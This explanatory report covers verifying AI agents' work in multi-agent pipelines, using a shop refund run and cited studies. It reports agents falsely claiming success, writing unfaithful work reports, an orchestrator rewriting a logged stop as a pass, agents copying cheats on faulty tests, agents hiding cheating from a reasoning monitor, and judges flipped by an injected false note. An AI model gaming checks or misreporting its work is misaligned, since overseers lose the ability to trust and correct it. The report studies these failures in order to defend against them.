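The A2A protocol gives a receiver standard ways to ask for input or refuse a task. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists nine task states. Two are active ("submitted" and "working"), four are final ("completed", "failed", "canceled" and "rejected"), and two interrupt the task ("input required" and "authentication required"). The ninth is a placeholder for an unspecified state.

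A receiver that needs an answer sets the task to "input required", and the sender can reply within the same task. If credentials are missing, the receiver uses "authentication required" instead. According to Google Cloud, a receiver may reject a task when it arrives or later, once it determines that it can't or won't go ahead. Rejection is final, so if B rejects A's list because of duplicates, the orchestrator has to open a new task for the corrected list. Any further message to the old task produces an error.

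An orchestrator has to handle these interruptions. Ghumare's sample program treats a task as over when it reaches one of the four final states. An orchestrator that watches only for those states could leave a question unanswered indefinitely.

The protocol does not determine whether the receiver asks the right question or whether the answer is true. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at Eon, a data company, report that A2A also did not transmit the identity of the person behind a request, or enough about the origin of an answer for a second person to check it. They would still choose A2A. In the A²-Failures study, replacing the protocol with a simpler message relay made no systematic difference to the results. The shop would have to put the approval record and the file's fingerprint into the messages itself.

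### Who is responsible along a chain

When a worker delegates further, the orchestrator may not know who did the work. Under the rules that Tomašev and colleagues propose, B remains responsible for everything it accepted, even if it passes the customers with two faulty orders to its helper, D. B can't excuse a wrong refund by blaming D. The orchestrator enforces its contract with B, which enforces a separate contract with D.

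B therefore has to check D's work before using it. B then sends the orchestrator its own results and a signed record of that check. The orchestrator verifies B's part directly, and for D's part it verifies that B checked properly. If both pass, it issues B a signed completion record that names the task, the date and the specification that B met. Others can consult B's accumulated records before giving it more work.

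The signature shows who vouched for the work and that nobody has altered the record since, but not whether the check was any good. If B glanced at three of D's 31 refunds and approved all 31, its signed record would look the same as one based on a full recalculation. The record should include the method and the result, such as "recalculated all 31 from the order data, no differences". Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify an agent's checking methods, but they have not tested any of this.

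In a long chain, the person who gave the original instruction can't follow every step. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens afterwards or stop and ask that person for renewed authority. An AI agent can't pay damages, so the company that operates it has to bear the liability. If a chain includes another company's agent, a firebreak could decide which company bears a loss. In the refund run, every agent belongs to the shop, so only stopping to ask provides any protection, and the finance department's approval serves that purpose.

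### Agent C's checks in the refund run

C receives B's note at 10:25 and runs its checks at 10:30. Finance approves the refunds at 14:05, and C has to run the checks again because some of the answers may have changed:

| Check | At 10:30 | At 14:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | `refunds.csv` matches its fingerprint, and there are no new refunds by hand | The file is unchanged, but an employee has refunded three customers |
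| Sender | The task came from the orchestrator's account | No change |
| Instructions | The contract asks for payment today, and the note forbids it before approval | Both now allow payment |
| Evidence | The approval record contains no decision | Finance has approved version 1, the version C holds |
| Budget | A batch payment fits | No change |
| Response | Ask finance to review the file, report "waiting for approval" and stop | Read back the plan, then pay |

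In A2A, C's task would be in the state "input required" between the two rounds. If B tells C at noon that finance has agreed, C treats this as a claim and checks the approval record, which is still empty. If finance later approves a version 2 that C does not have, C must not pay from version 1.

The three customers were owed 39 euros each, so C removes 117 euros from the batch. Its read-back is "1,237 payments, 48,183.00 euros in total, none to the three customers already refunded". The payment program calculates the same figures from the approved file and the payment records, and releases the credentials only if they match. The program checks for recent refunds again just before it sends the batch, in case an employee has made another one. C can leave out the three customers without a new approval because it is paying less than finance allowed, but it would need one to add a customer or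 raise an amount.

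## Checking the delivery before the next step starts

The orchestrator has to decide whether B's file is good enough to pass on to C. B has reported that the file is complete, but agents report unfinished work as complete too often for the orchestrator to treat the report as proof.

### How often work reports are wrong

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared the claims in 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers with records of what the agents had done. They sampled the reports from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions from public software projects. They classed a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or supported less than it asserted. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

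A report can get a detail wrong about work that is otherwise fine, so this rate is not the share of work that failed. It may be an underestimate, because the researchers could not settle every claim and counted only those they could show to be unfaithful. The developers in SWE-chat were early adopters who chose to share their sessions, so the rate may differ among other developers.

To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, the researchers analysed a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and the agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported:

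| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after sending its work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent counted 14 open to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent player without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a new version "deployed and healthy", but the health check concerned the old one |

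The shares add up to more than 100% because a claim can belong to several categories. Many of these agents had done real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, so a gate that checked only the test results would have accepted a delivery that never reached its destination.

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra and the four categories to check each claim in a report against the agent's records. On 2,356 claims, it found 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of its alarms were correct. Given only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The researchers who defined the categories also labelled the claims, which may favour their detector. The detector uses only the records, so it can't detect a problem that left no trace in them.

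### Claiming success after a failure

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies the narrower question of how often an agent that has failed at a task claims to have completed it. On tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a program compares the final state of the simulated company's systems with the correct one. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 48% of failed retail runs. In one example, an airline agent told a customer that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it.

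In telecom tasks, the share was only 3%. The simulated customer in those tasks could check the result independently, which may have exposed false claims before the conversation ended. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because telecom was the only field where the customer could do this, and it differed from the other fields in more ways than that.

These percentages are shares of failures, but an orchestrator needs the share of success claims that are false. In Advani's data, agents completed 8,146 runs correctly and falsely claimed success in another 616. If every correct run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims would be false.

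The share can be much higher on harder tasks, even with newer models. In *RUIBench* (2026), where agents controlled simulated robots, Claude Opus 5.5 claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed runs, and 26.0% of its completion claims were false. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 70.9% and 21.8%. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), another robot benchmark, agents claimed success in only 15.0% to 34.2% of failed attempts, so the rate depends heavily on the task and the setup.

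The robot agents often had access to evidence that their claims were false. A fresh model shown the final camera images recognised 70.2% of Claude's false claims and 80.9% of GPT-6 Astra's. Most of the false claims came from agents that had not looked again before reporting. The fresh model that judged GPT-6 Astra's runs was another copy of GPT-6 Astra, so a separate check can help even if the checker is no more capable than the worker.

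But what the checker sees matters. Advani asked five models to judge from transcripts whether the agent had succeeded. Their best AUROC was below 0.65. This measure is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving the judges the full task specification did not help. They tended to believe confident closing messages, which false successes produce.

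A simple statistical classifier that looked for telltale word patterns reached 0.83. When it flagged a tenth of all runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. Half of its flags were false alarms, so it is better for choosing which runs a person should review than for accepting work.

FaithDetector did much better than Advani's judges, but it used a newer model and answered an easier question. It checked whether the records supported a particular claim, whereas the judges had to infer from a conversation whether a whole task had succeeded.

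### A contract that the agent cannot declare fulfilled

An orchestrator doesn't have to rely on reports or transcripts if a program can observe the result directly. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, tested this on a live data service that connects several independently operated storage sites. In the placement task, an agent had to copy a file to a particular site and confirm it had arrived. In the deletion task, it had to remove a file from every site. Changes take time to spread between the sites, so a command can succeed well before it takes effect.

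Each task had a completion contract, which an operator filled in from a template before the agent started. The contract contained a predicate, a condition that a program can test. For placement, the file's size at the target site had to equal its expected size in bytes. For deletion, the file's path had to be gone and no site could still hold any of its data. Both tasks had a deadline of 30 seconds.

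An observer program outside the agent's session read the state of the service every three seconds until the deadline. It could not change anything, and the agent never saw its readings. It then gave one of three verdicts:

- **Fulfilled:** at least one reading before the deadline satisfied the predicate.
- **Violated:** the observer could read the state, but the readings did not establish the predicate in time.
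- **Not determined:** the observer could not read enough to decide.

If the file arrived after 35 seconds, the verdict remained "violated". The late arrival affects what to do next, but not whether the agent met the original deadline.

Seven models attempted each task eight times, giving 56 trials per task. The researchers first ran the trials without a gate and compared five policies for accepting the work. They also ran 56 placement trials with an artificial 35-second delay, so that no file could arrive in time. The table shows how many missed tasks each policy accepted, and how many fulfilled placements it failed to accept:

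| Acceptance policy | Missed placements accepted (of 23) | Fulfilled placements not accepted (of 33) | Delayed placements accepted (of 56) | Missed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the agent's report | 21 | 9 | 37 | 12 |
| Accept unless a command or health check raises an alarm | 14 | 1 | 47 | 11 |
| Ask a model to judge the transcript | 0 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Read the state once, when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
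| Read the state until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row contains only zeros because it is the baseline for the other policies. The other rows show how much each policy misses. Agents declared 21 of the 23 missed placements complete. Health monitoring did especially badly when transfers were slow, because every command succeeded and every component was working.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, accepted almost no missed tasks, but it also failed to accept 20 of 33 fulfilled placements and all 40 fulfilled deletions. A low false-pass rate alone doesn't show that a gate works, because a gate that accepts nothing also has no false passes. A check that read the state once worked almost perfectly for placements but accepted 9 of the 16 missed deletions, so its success on one task is weak evidence that it will work on another.

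In 20 of the 21 false placement reports, the agent had already checked something, so telling agents to check their own work would not have been enough. Six agents found nothing at the target site and reported success anyway. Five took the successful submission of a transfer job as proof that the file had arrived, and four read the size of the whole folder instead of the file's. In the other five cases, the file arrived too late.

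### What happened when the gate was enforced

Orzechowski and colleagues then ran new trials in which the system let a completion report through only after a "fulfilled" verdict. When a first attempt failed, the system called the agent again with the exact target, waited for a slow transfer, or checked once more, depending on the evidence. Each trial had up to three cycles.

Without the artificial delay, all 56 placement trials ended in a verified completion, 29 of them only after recovery. With the delay, every first attempt missed its deadline, but 53 of the 56 trials succeeded later, and the other three ended as explicitly unverified. The gate therefore accepted 109 placements, and later observations contradicted none of them, though with a sample of this size the true contradiction rate could still be as high as 3.4%. All 50 deletion trials with the gate also ended in a verified completion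 without a later contradiction.

However, the later observations tested the same condition, so a file with the right size but corrupted contents would have passed both times. The result shows that the gate reliably enforced its condition, but someone still has to choose a condition that covers what matters.

Recovery worked better because the system's response depended on why an attempt had failed. If the system had always waited, at most 40 of the 56 ordinary placement trials would have succeeded, since waiting can't complete a transfer that the agent never started.

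In another comparison, the researchers gave some agents the contract's target, condition and deadline, and told them to keep checking until the task succeeded or time ran out. Missed placements fell from 23 to 8 of 56, and no agent chose the wrong target, compared with 10 without these instructions. But the agents reported six of the eight missed placements as complete. Telling workers exactly what the gate will test is therefore worthwhile, but it doesn't make their reports reliable enough to replace the gate.

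The gate was cheap, raising model spending by 5% to 17% for the two models with billing data, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Eight ordinary placement trials on Sonnet cost $1.84 with the gate and $1.57 without it. Observing 100 open contracts at once took about a third of one processor core. These figures exclude the cost of the storage service.

The experiment covered only one service and two tasks whose results a program can easily test. Error rates will differ elsewhere, but the method should work for most tasks that end in a visible change to a database, an account or a file.

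### The order of checks

No single check is enough for every delivery. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends choosing between fixed tests, fresh observations of the service and expert review according to the task. When a delivery needs several of these, it makes sense to run them in five stages, starting with the checks that take little effort and give certain results.

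The first stage checks that the deliverable exists and is the right one. In *StateAct*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) built a gate for agents that operate desktop software. The gate receives the task and the saved files but not the agent's account of its work. In one run, an agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. The downloads folder had a file with all 14, but the calendar contained only eight, so the gate rejected the work. The orchestrator should also confirm that the worker produced the result during this run. *Task-State Governance* (2026) requires visible evidence of the change, because an agent could otherwise take credit for something that was already there, such as a refund file from last month.

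The second stage tests the format, because a program has to be able to read the file before it can test the contents.

The third stage tests the contents with code. StateAct's gate shows why the first two stages are not enough. It passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, mostly because the file was in the right place and form but contained the wrong values or reflected a misread instruction. The gate was still useful, as the share of tasks solved completely fell from 26.9% to 23.1% without it. But it had no correct answers to compare with, and a checker that derives the values again from the same source, with the same interpretation, will repeat the mistake. A content test is therefore much stronger if it has a second source.

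The fourth stage checks the actual state of whatever the work was meant to change. The check should cover the whole result, since every step can succeed while the task fails. In *RUIBench*, automatic checks of each grasp and placement did not increase the success rate and only slightly reduced false claims of completion. This stage should also look for changes the worker was not supposed to make. *Task-State Governance* confirms that protected fields still have their old values.

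Judgement by a model or a person comes last, because it costs the most and gives the least consistent answers. It should cover only what code can't settle, such as whether the reason for an exception is plausible. In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, Meiklejohn (2026) advises checking work in a different form from the one the agent produced it in, for example by looking at a web page instead of rereading its code. This is a practitioner's advice, without measurements, but it fits the finding that judges of transcripts believe confident messages. A model that judges a delivery should therefore see the deliverable and the records, and answer specific questions about them.

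### Who runs the gate

An orchestrator that is a language model may not enforce its own checks. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, studied nine pieces of work in seven of their own projects, in which a Claude model directed other agents. After each block of work, this orchestrator compared the files with an earlier inventory and was supposed to stop if it found a change that no task had declared. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped because of them in only four. In one case, it logged a stop and seconds later ran a script to rewrite the entry as a pass. The script changed the wrong row, so the original entry survived.

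Most of the undeclared changes were harmless. Six of the 11 cases involved a program that syncs files with the cloud, and in some others the orchestrator was doing what the users had asked, so continuing was often reasonable. But a gate is little use if the agent under pressure to finish can decide when it applies. A program should run the checks and store the results where no agent can edit them.

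*Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system in which workers can only propose that a task is complete, and a verifier with read-only access decides. The verifier does not accept work if the evidence is missing, weak or outdated, and the orchestrator is not allowed to change a worker's "partial" to "complete". The paper gives no evidence that this design improves results.

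### When the result is "not determined"

A check can return no result because a database is unreachable, a record is missing or a judge returns unreadable output. The gate must not treat a missing result as a pass. The study of 496 call sites found this mistake repeatedly.

Treating an unclear response as a failure can be just as harmful. If the connection breaks before the bank confirms C's batch, and the orchestrator then orders a second attempt, the shop may pay more than 1,200 customers twice. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends that, after an unclear response, the system ask the service what happened before submitting anything again.

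A better approach is to defer the decision when the evidence is unclear. *Gamma* (2026) describes a robot system whose verifier can accept, correct, reject or defer a claim. A deferred claim has no effect, and the verifier tests it again at each step. If it isn't yet clear that the robot has pressed a button, the robot keeps trying. Repeating the action is fine for a button, but for a payment the system should repeat only the check.

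An open question also needs a time limit and an owner. For the refunds, the program could query the bank every ten minutes for two hours and then alert a named person in the finance department. Until someone knows what happened, nobody may pay those customers again, and no later step may treat them as refunded.

"Not determined" is different from "not yet due". If C has until noon tomorrow and the bank has not settled every payment by tonight, nothing is wrong with the check, and the orchestrator only has to wait.

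### Starting the next step early

Waiting for every check can be slow, especially if a person has to do one of them. In the refund run, finance takes more than three hours to review the file. Some later work can begin in the meantime if the orchestrator treats it as provisional.

*FinCUABuild* (2026) describes eleven agents that build tests for financial software. An agent's work goes to the next agent only if both the result and the record of its tool calls pass their checks. If the system finds a violation, it rolls back and recomputes whatever depended on the faulty part. A provisional start also relies on being able to roll back and recompute, so the orchestrator must record which version of the file each later step used.

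It is also essential that the early work can be thrown away. An agent could draft the letters to customers while finance reviews the refunds, but it must not send them. The decision then depends on a simple comparison:

```
chance of rejection × cost of the wasted work  <  value of the time saved
```

If the drafts cost 5 euros and finance rejects one file in ten, the expected waste is 50 cents, a small price for having the letters ready that afternoon. Saving time doesn't justify paying early, though, because the shop may never get the money back.

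Unfinished deliveries need a similar rule. In *Game-Creation-Agents* (2026), agents report the work they return as done, partial or blocked. The orchestrator keeps the valid parts of a partial result and continues only if doing so is safe. It never continues past a blocked result. B's contract already lets finance review a partial refund file, but the orchestrator must keep the missing customers on a list of open work.

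### Accepting the refund file

Suppose B reports at 10:20 that it has finished. The orchestrator's program runs the first four stages in a few seconds, and people deal with the last:

| Stage | Check on B's delivery | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and identity | Both files are in `refund-run/B`, date from this run and used version 3 of A's list | Pass |
| Format | Every row has a customer number, a whole number of cents above zero and the currency EUR | Pass |
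| Contents | Every customer on A's list appears exactly once, every amount matches a recalculation, and the sum matches the control total | Pass |
| Real state | B changed nothing outside its folder | Pass |
| Judgement | Finance reviews the largest refunds, the 31 combined ones and a few original invoices | Open until 14:05 |

A control total is a sum that someone calculates separately so that they can compare it with the sum of a file. The program calculates it from the billing and payment records, without using A's list or B's amounts:

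```
charged for all faulty orders        19,914,000 cents
correct price of those orders      − 15,036,000
already refunded by 10:00          −     48,000
control total                         4,830,000 cents
```

The refunds in B's file also add up to 4,830,000 cents, which matches the figure in B's report. Since all the amounts are whole cents, the program can require an exact match.

The size of a difference often indicates its cause. If B had entered every amount in euros, the sum would be 48,300, exactly a hundredth of the control total. If A had left out two customers owed 39 euros each, the sum would be 7,800 cents too low. Recalculating B's rows would not reveal the omission, because the missing customers have no rows.

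But a matching total doesn't prove that each refund is right. If B paid one customer 10 euros too much and another 10 euros too little, the total would still match, so the program also recalculates every row. Neither check would catch a mistake in the pricing rules, since B and the program both use them, so finance compares a few refunds with the original invoices.

B should know the formula for each refund but not the control total. If B knew the total and its own sum were 7,800 cents too low, it could add that amount to some row to make the file match.

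After the first four stages, the program stores the results with the file's fingerprint and releases the file to finance and C. C may run its own checks and prepare the batch, but it cannot pay until it has the approval. If B changes the file later, the new version has to go through the gate again.

C's own delivery needs a different check, because what matters is money arriving in customers' accounts. C sends payments to 1,237 customers that afternoon and reports that it is finished. The contract could require the bank's records to show one settled payment per customer, totaling 4,818,300 cents, by noon the next day. If the bank rejects a dozen payments in the morning, only 1,225 will have settled by noon, and the verdict will be "violated" even though every command that C sent succeeded.

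The orchestrator can still use the bank's records for each customer separately, sending 1,225 letters announcing that the refund has arrived and holding back the other 12. If it can't reach the bank's records at noon, the verdict is "not determined", and it has to hold all 1,237 letters.

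## How far the checks can be trusted

The checks on B's file and C's payments can reject correct work or pass incorrect work. The probability that work is correct once it has passed depends on how often the work is correct before the check, how often the check passes correct work, and how often it passes incorrect work.

### What a gate buys

Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, a the chance that right work passes, and b the chance that wrong work passes. The false-pass rate is then b, and the false-alarm rate is 1 − a. An attempt is right and passes with probability pa. It is wrong and passes anyway with probability (1 − p)b. The share of accepted work that is right is therefore:

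```
P(right | accepted) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)
```

If p = 0.9, a = 0.95 and b = 0.2, then of 1,000 attempts, 900 are right and 855 of those pass, while 100 are wrong and 20 of those pass. So 855 of the 875 accepted attempts, or 97.7%, are right. The gate rejects the other 125, although 45 of them are right.

If the worker tries again after each rejection, a step needs 1 / (pa + (1 − p)b) attempts on average, which is 1.14 here. Over six steps, the effect is large:

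| Gate after each step | Accepted work that is right | All six steps right | Expected attempts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 53% | 6.0 |
| Passes 20% of wrong work | 97.7% | 87% | 6.9 |
| Passes 60% of wrong work | 93.4% | 67% | 6.6 |

The last row could describe a checker that misses the same errors as the worker. The worker needs fewer attempts with this checker than with the better gate, so someone watching only the number of retries would prefer it.

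The calculation assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, that each retry has the same chance of being right however many attempts have failed, and that the worker keeps trying until something passes. The assumption about retries is the weakest. Suppose the 90% means that the worker always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. With unlimited retries, a wrong answer to the tenth task eventually passes the gate, and the success rate is 90%, the same as with no gate. With at most three attempts per task, 94.9% of the accepted work is right. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) makes the same point about gates in general, that each extra attempt raises the overall chance of a false pass.

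### How often model judges are wrong

A program that compares totals will rarely miss the faults it was written for. Model judges miss far more. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gave three of them the patches that 35 coding agents had written for 250 software issues, and compared their verdicts with test results. The last column puts each judge's median error rates into the formula, again with p = 0.9:

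| Judge | Wrong patches passed | Right patches rejected | Six gated steps all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% | 63% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% | 72% |

Any of these judges would be only slightly better than no gate. Some of the apparent false passes may be due to errors in the tests. A separate model's verdict differed from the test result for 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted, but adjusting for such differences lowered the average false-pass rates by only two to four percentage points.

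On the same issues, judges also accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the weaker half, presumably because a capable agent's failures look more like successes. Using a better worker therefore raises p but may also raise b.

A judge can also apply a different standard from the orchestrator's. In customer-service conversations, GPT-6 Sol rejected 79% of the runs that had left the database in the correct state. Many of its objections to one agent cited a rule against calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn, which doesn't affect the reference score. As a result, GPT-6 Sol rated one retail agent 17.8 points above another that was actually 9 points better. One transcript judge likewise rejected most of the file placements that had been fulfilled.

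### What changes when the checker sees the evidence

An agent's account of its own work was not a good substitute for evidence in either Li's study or Advani's. Li's coding judges saw the issue and the patch but could not run anything, and adding the agent's closing message changed their false-pass rates by less than 1.5 points. Advani found that confident closing messages misled judges of customer-service runs, perhaps because a conversation gives a judge less to go on than a patch does.

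A test by Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows that a checker can catch more faults when it has more evidence. It uses a simulated refund desk, where a program takes correct runs and plants one fault in each copy, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of fault leave the reply to the customer unchanged. A small model that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault, but it flagged the fault-free originals just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones. The same model, shown every step and told to check each one, flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

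The judge's instructions mattered as well as what it could see. When the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, its detection rate on these faults fell from 100% to 69%. The judge told to check the steps usually accepted invented promises in the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. A judge should therefore get a separate question for each thing it has to check.

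Judges that can open files and query databases do better still. In *AJ-Bench*, by Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), tool access raised the average F1 score by 0.13, to 0.72. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken detections. These judges still make many errors, some of them after finding the right evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence to such judges' instructions, saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. This overturned up to 40% of their correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved but still marked the run as a failure.

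In at least two thirds of these reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. On four of the five sets of tasks, a false claim of failure did more damage than a false claim of success. The orchestrator should therefore withhold earlier verdicts from a judge, including B's "complete" and any previous reviewer's opinion.

### Errors that checkers share

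Taking a vote among several judges helps less than you would expect from their number. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) calculates that five agents that are each wrong 5% of the time will produce a wrong majority 0.11% of the time. The calculation assumes that their errors are independent. If all five are wrong on the same 2% of tasks, the vote is wrong at least 2% of the time, about 18 times the calculated rate.

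Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap among models that had to pick the better of two answers. If n judges' errors have an average correlation r, they carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

```
n / (1 + (n − 1)r)
```

The errors of ten judges built from five open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

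Using a model from another supplier may not solve this. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies as between three Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models generally. Combining leading models with weaker ones raised the independent information to the equivalent of 3.8 judges, but the three leading models alone were more accurate (93.3% against 91.5%).

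Those judges compared answers, so the figures may differ for checks of agents' work. Asking one model repeatedly doesn't solve the problem either. In Mohammadi's test, a vote over three samples tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because the samples mostly missed the same faults. A second source of evidence is more useful than a second opinion, as the camera images in the robot tasks showed. Checkers that don't share a model can still miss the same faults, as B and the recalculation program do with the pricing rules.

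### When passing the check becomes the goal

Retries and training that rewards a pass both select for work that passes. This favours right work, but also wrong work that the gate can't detect, and the proportion of each depends on how hard the task is. If the gate from the first example (a = 0.95, b = 0.2) checks a worker that is right only 10% of the time, 35% of the accepted work is right. Li cites earlier research in which training against a fixed automatic judge eventually made the work worse while its scores kept rising.

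Some gates pass even when an agent has done nothing. Bhardwaj and colleagues shipped a bookkeeping gate that required debits to equal credits and every transaction to have a category. An empty ledger satisfies both conditions. An empty refund file would likewise pass a check that every amount in the file matches a recalculation, so the shop's gate also requires every customer on A's list to appear.

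Penalties can also backfire. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers trained agents with a monitor that read their reasoning. Under strong pressure, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing it in what they wrote. Keeping part of the test hidden is safer, as the shop does with its control total.

### How cheating spreads

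Vaid's own study, from November 2026, uses 17 preregistered experiments to examine whether agents learn from each other to cheat. It involved 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade working around the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating.

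When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected based on the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced most of this increase to a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, against 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejection gave limited protection:

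- When an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.
- An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the workers who then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves.
- After an honest agent's warning, 20% cheated if the cheat had no label and 82% if the record called it accepted.

The habit of cheating partly carried over to later problems. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but every agent followed the rule on the next problem.

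Most of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, all the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Models also behaved very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more readily than an OpenAI model. The rates are therefore weak evidence about any other team, but the comparisons are convincing because the agents got identical cheats with different labels.

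Orzechowski and colleagues found that workers did better when they knew what the gate would test, whereas in Vaid's study a similar explanation led to cheating. This is probably because an honest worker could pass the gate in the first study but not the one in Vaid's. A gate that rejects correct work therefore not only causes retries but also leaves cheating as the only way to pass. Vaid recommends calling work accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and circulating warnings before then. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

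### Measuring a gate with planted faults

The shop can estimate a and b before it relies on a gate. It copies deliveries it knows are correct, has a program plant one fault in each copy, and runs the gate on both the originals and the copies. It then estimates a as the share of originals that pass and b as the share of faulty copies that pass. If the shop tested only the faulty copies, a gate that rejects at random would appear to detect faults, as Mohammadi's reply-only judge did.

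A gate must be tested with faults that nobody used to improve it, because catching familiar faults doesn't show that it will catch others. Bhardwaj and colleagues planted faults in the work of 69 automated tasks and found 47 defects in gates that had already passed review. After they repaired the gates, none of 209 planted faults got through. They then froze the gates and tried a new family of faults. The earlier faults had mostly wiped out a whole file, while the new ones kept the structure and removed the content, for example by leaving headings with nothing beneath them. Of 60 new faults, 14 (23%) got through.

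Even with fresh faults, a small test proves little. A gate that misses 5% of faults has about a 5% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching all 60 faults in a test. As a rule of thumb, if a gate misses none of n faults, its true miss rate is probably below 3/n.

The mix of planted faults matters as much as their number. The refund gate would catch every missing customer and every amount in the wrong unit, but it would miss every mistake in the pricing rules. If pricing mistakes make up a fifth of the faults in real runs, b is 0.2, however many missing customers the shop plants. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Mohammadi's step-checking judge flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops, but only 6 of 13 cases where a model had stopped early by itself. Adding faults from past runs makes the estimate more realistic.

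There is no good substitute for testing a checker on cases with known answers. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) estimated false-pass rates from how often a checker accepted the same plan when asked repeatedly. The estimates were 16 to 31 points too low for all eight Qwen set-ups. Error rates measured on one version of an agent also transfer poorly to the next. When Li used a judge's error rates on one version to correct the judge's scores for the next, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The shop should repeat the measurement whenever it changes the worker's model.

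### Where to put the checks

If a check costs c, it is worth adding when what it saves exceeds what it costs, including the false alarms:

```
(1 − p) × (1 − b) × L  >  c + p × (1 − a) × F
```

L is the loss avoided by catching a fault here instead of later or never, and F is the cost of handling a false alarm. If a review by a model costs 2 euros, a false alarm costs 20 euros, and p, a and b are as in the first example, the right side is 2.90 euros. If an undetected fault would cost 200 euros, the left side is 16 euros, so the review is worth its cost. For a draft letter that someone can correct for 10 euros, the left side is 80 cents, so the review isn't worth its cost.

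L is smaller when a later gate would catch the same fault, because the shop then loses only the work done in between. L is largest just before a payment. This suggests starting with checks just before irreversible actions, then asking whether earlier checks would save enough rework to justify adding them.

The six-step chain shows the trade-off. Imagine a single gate at the end that judges the whole result with the same a and b, and sends the entire chain back if it fails:

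| | Six gates | One gate at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted results that are right | 87% | 84% |
| Steps performed, on average | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Checks performed, on average | 6.9 | 1.7 |

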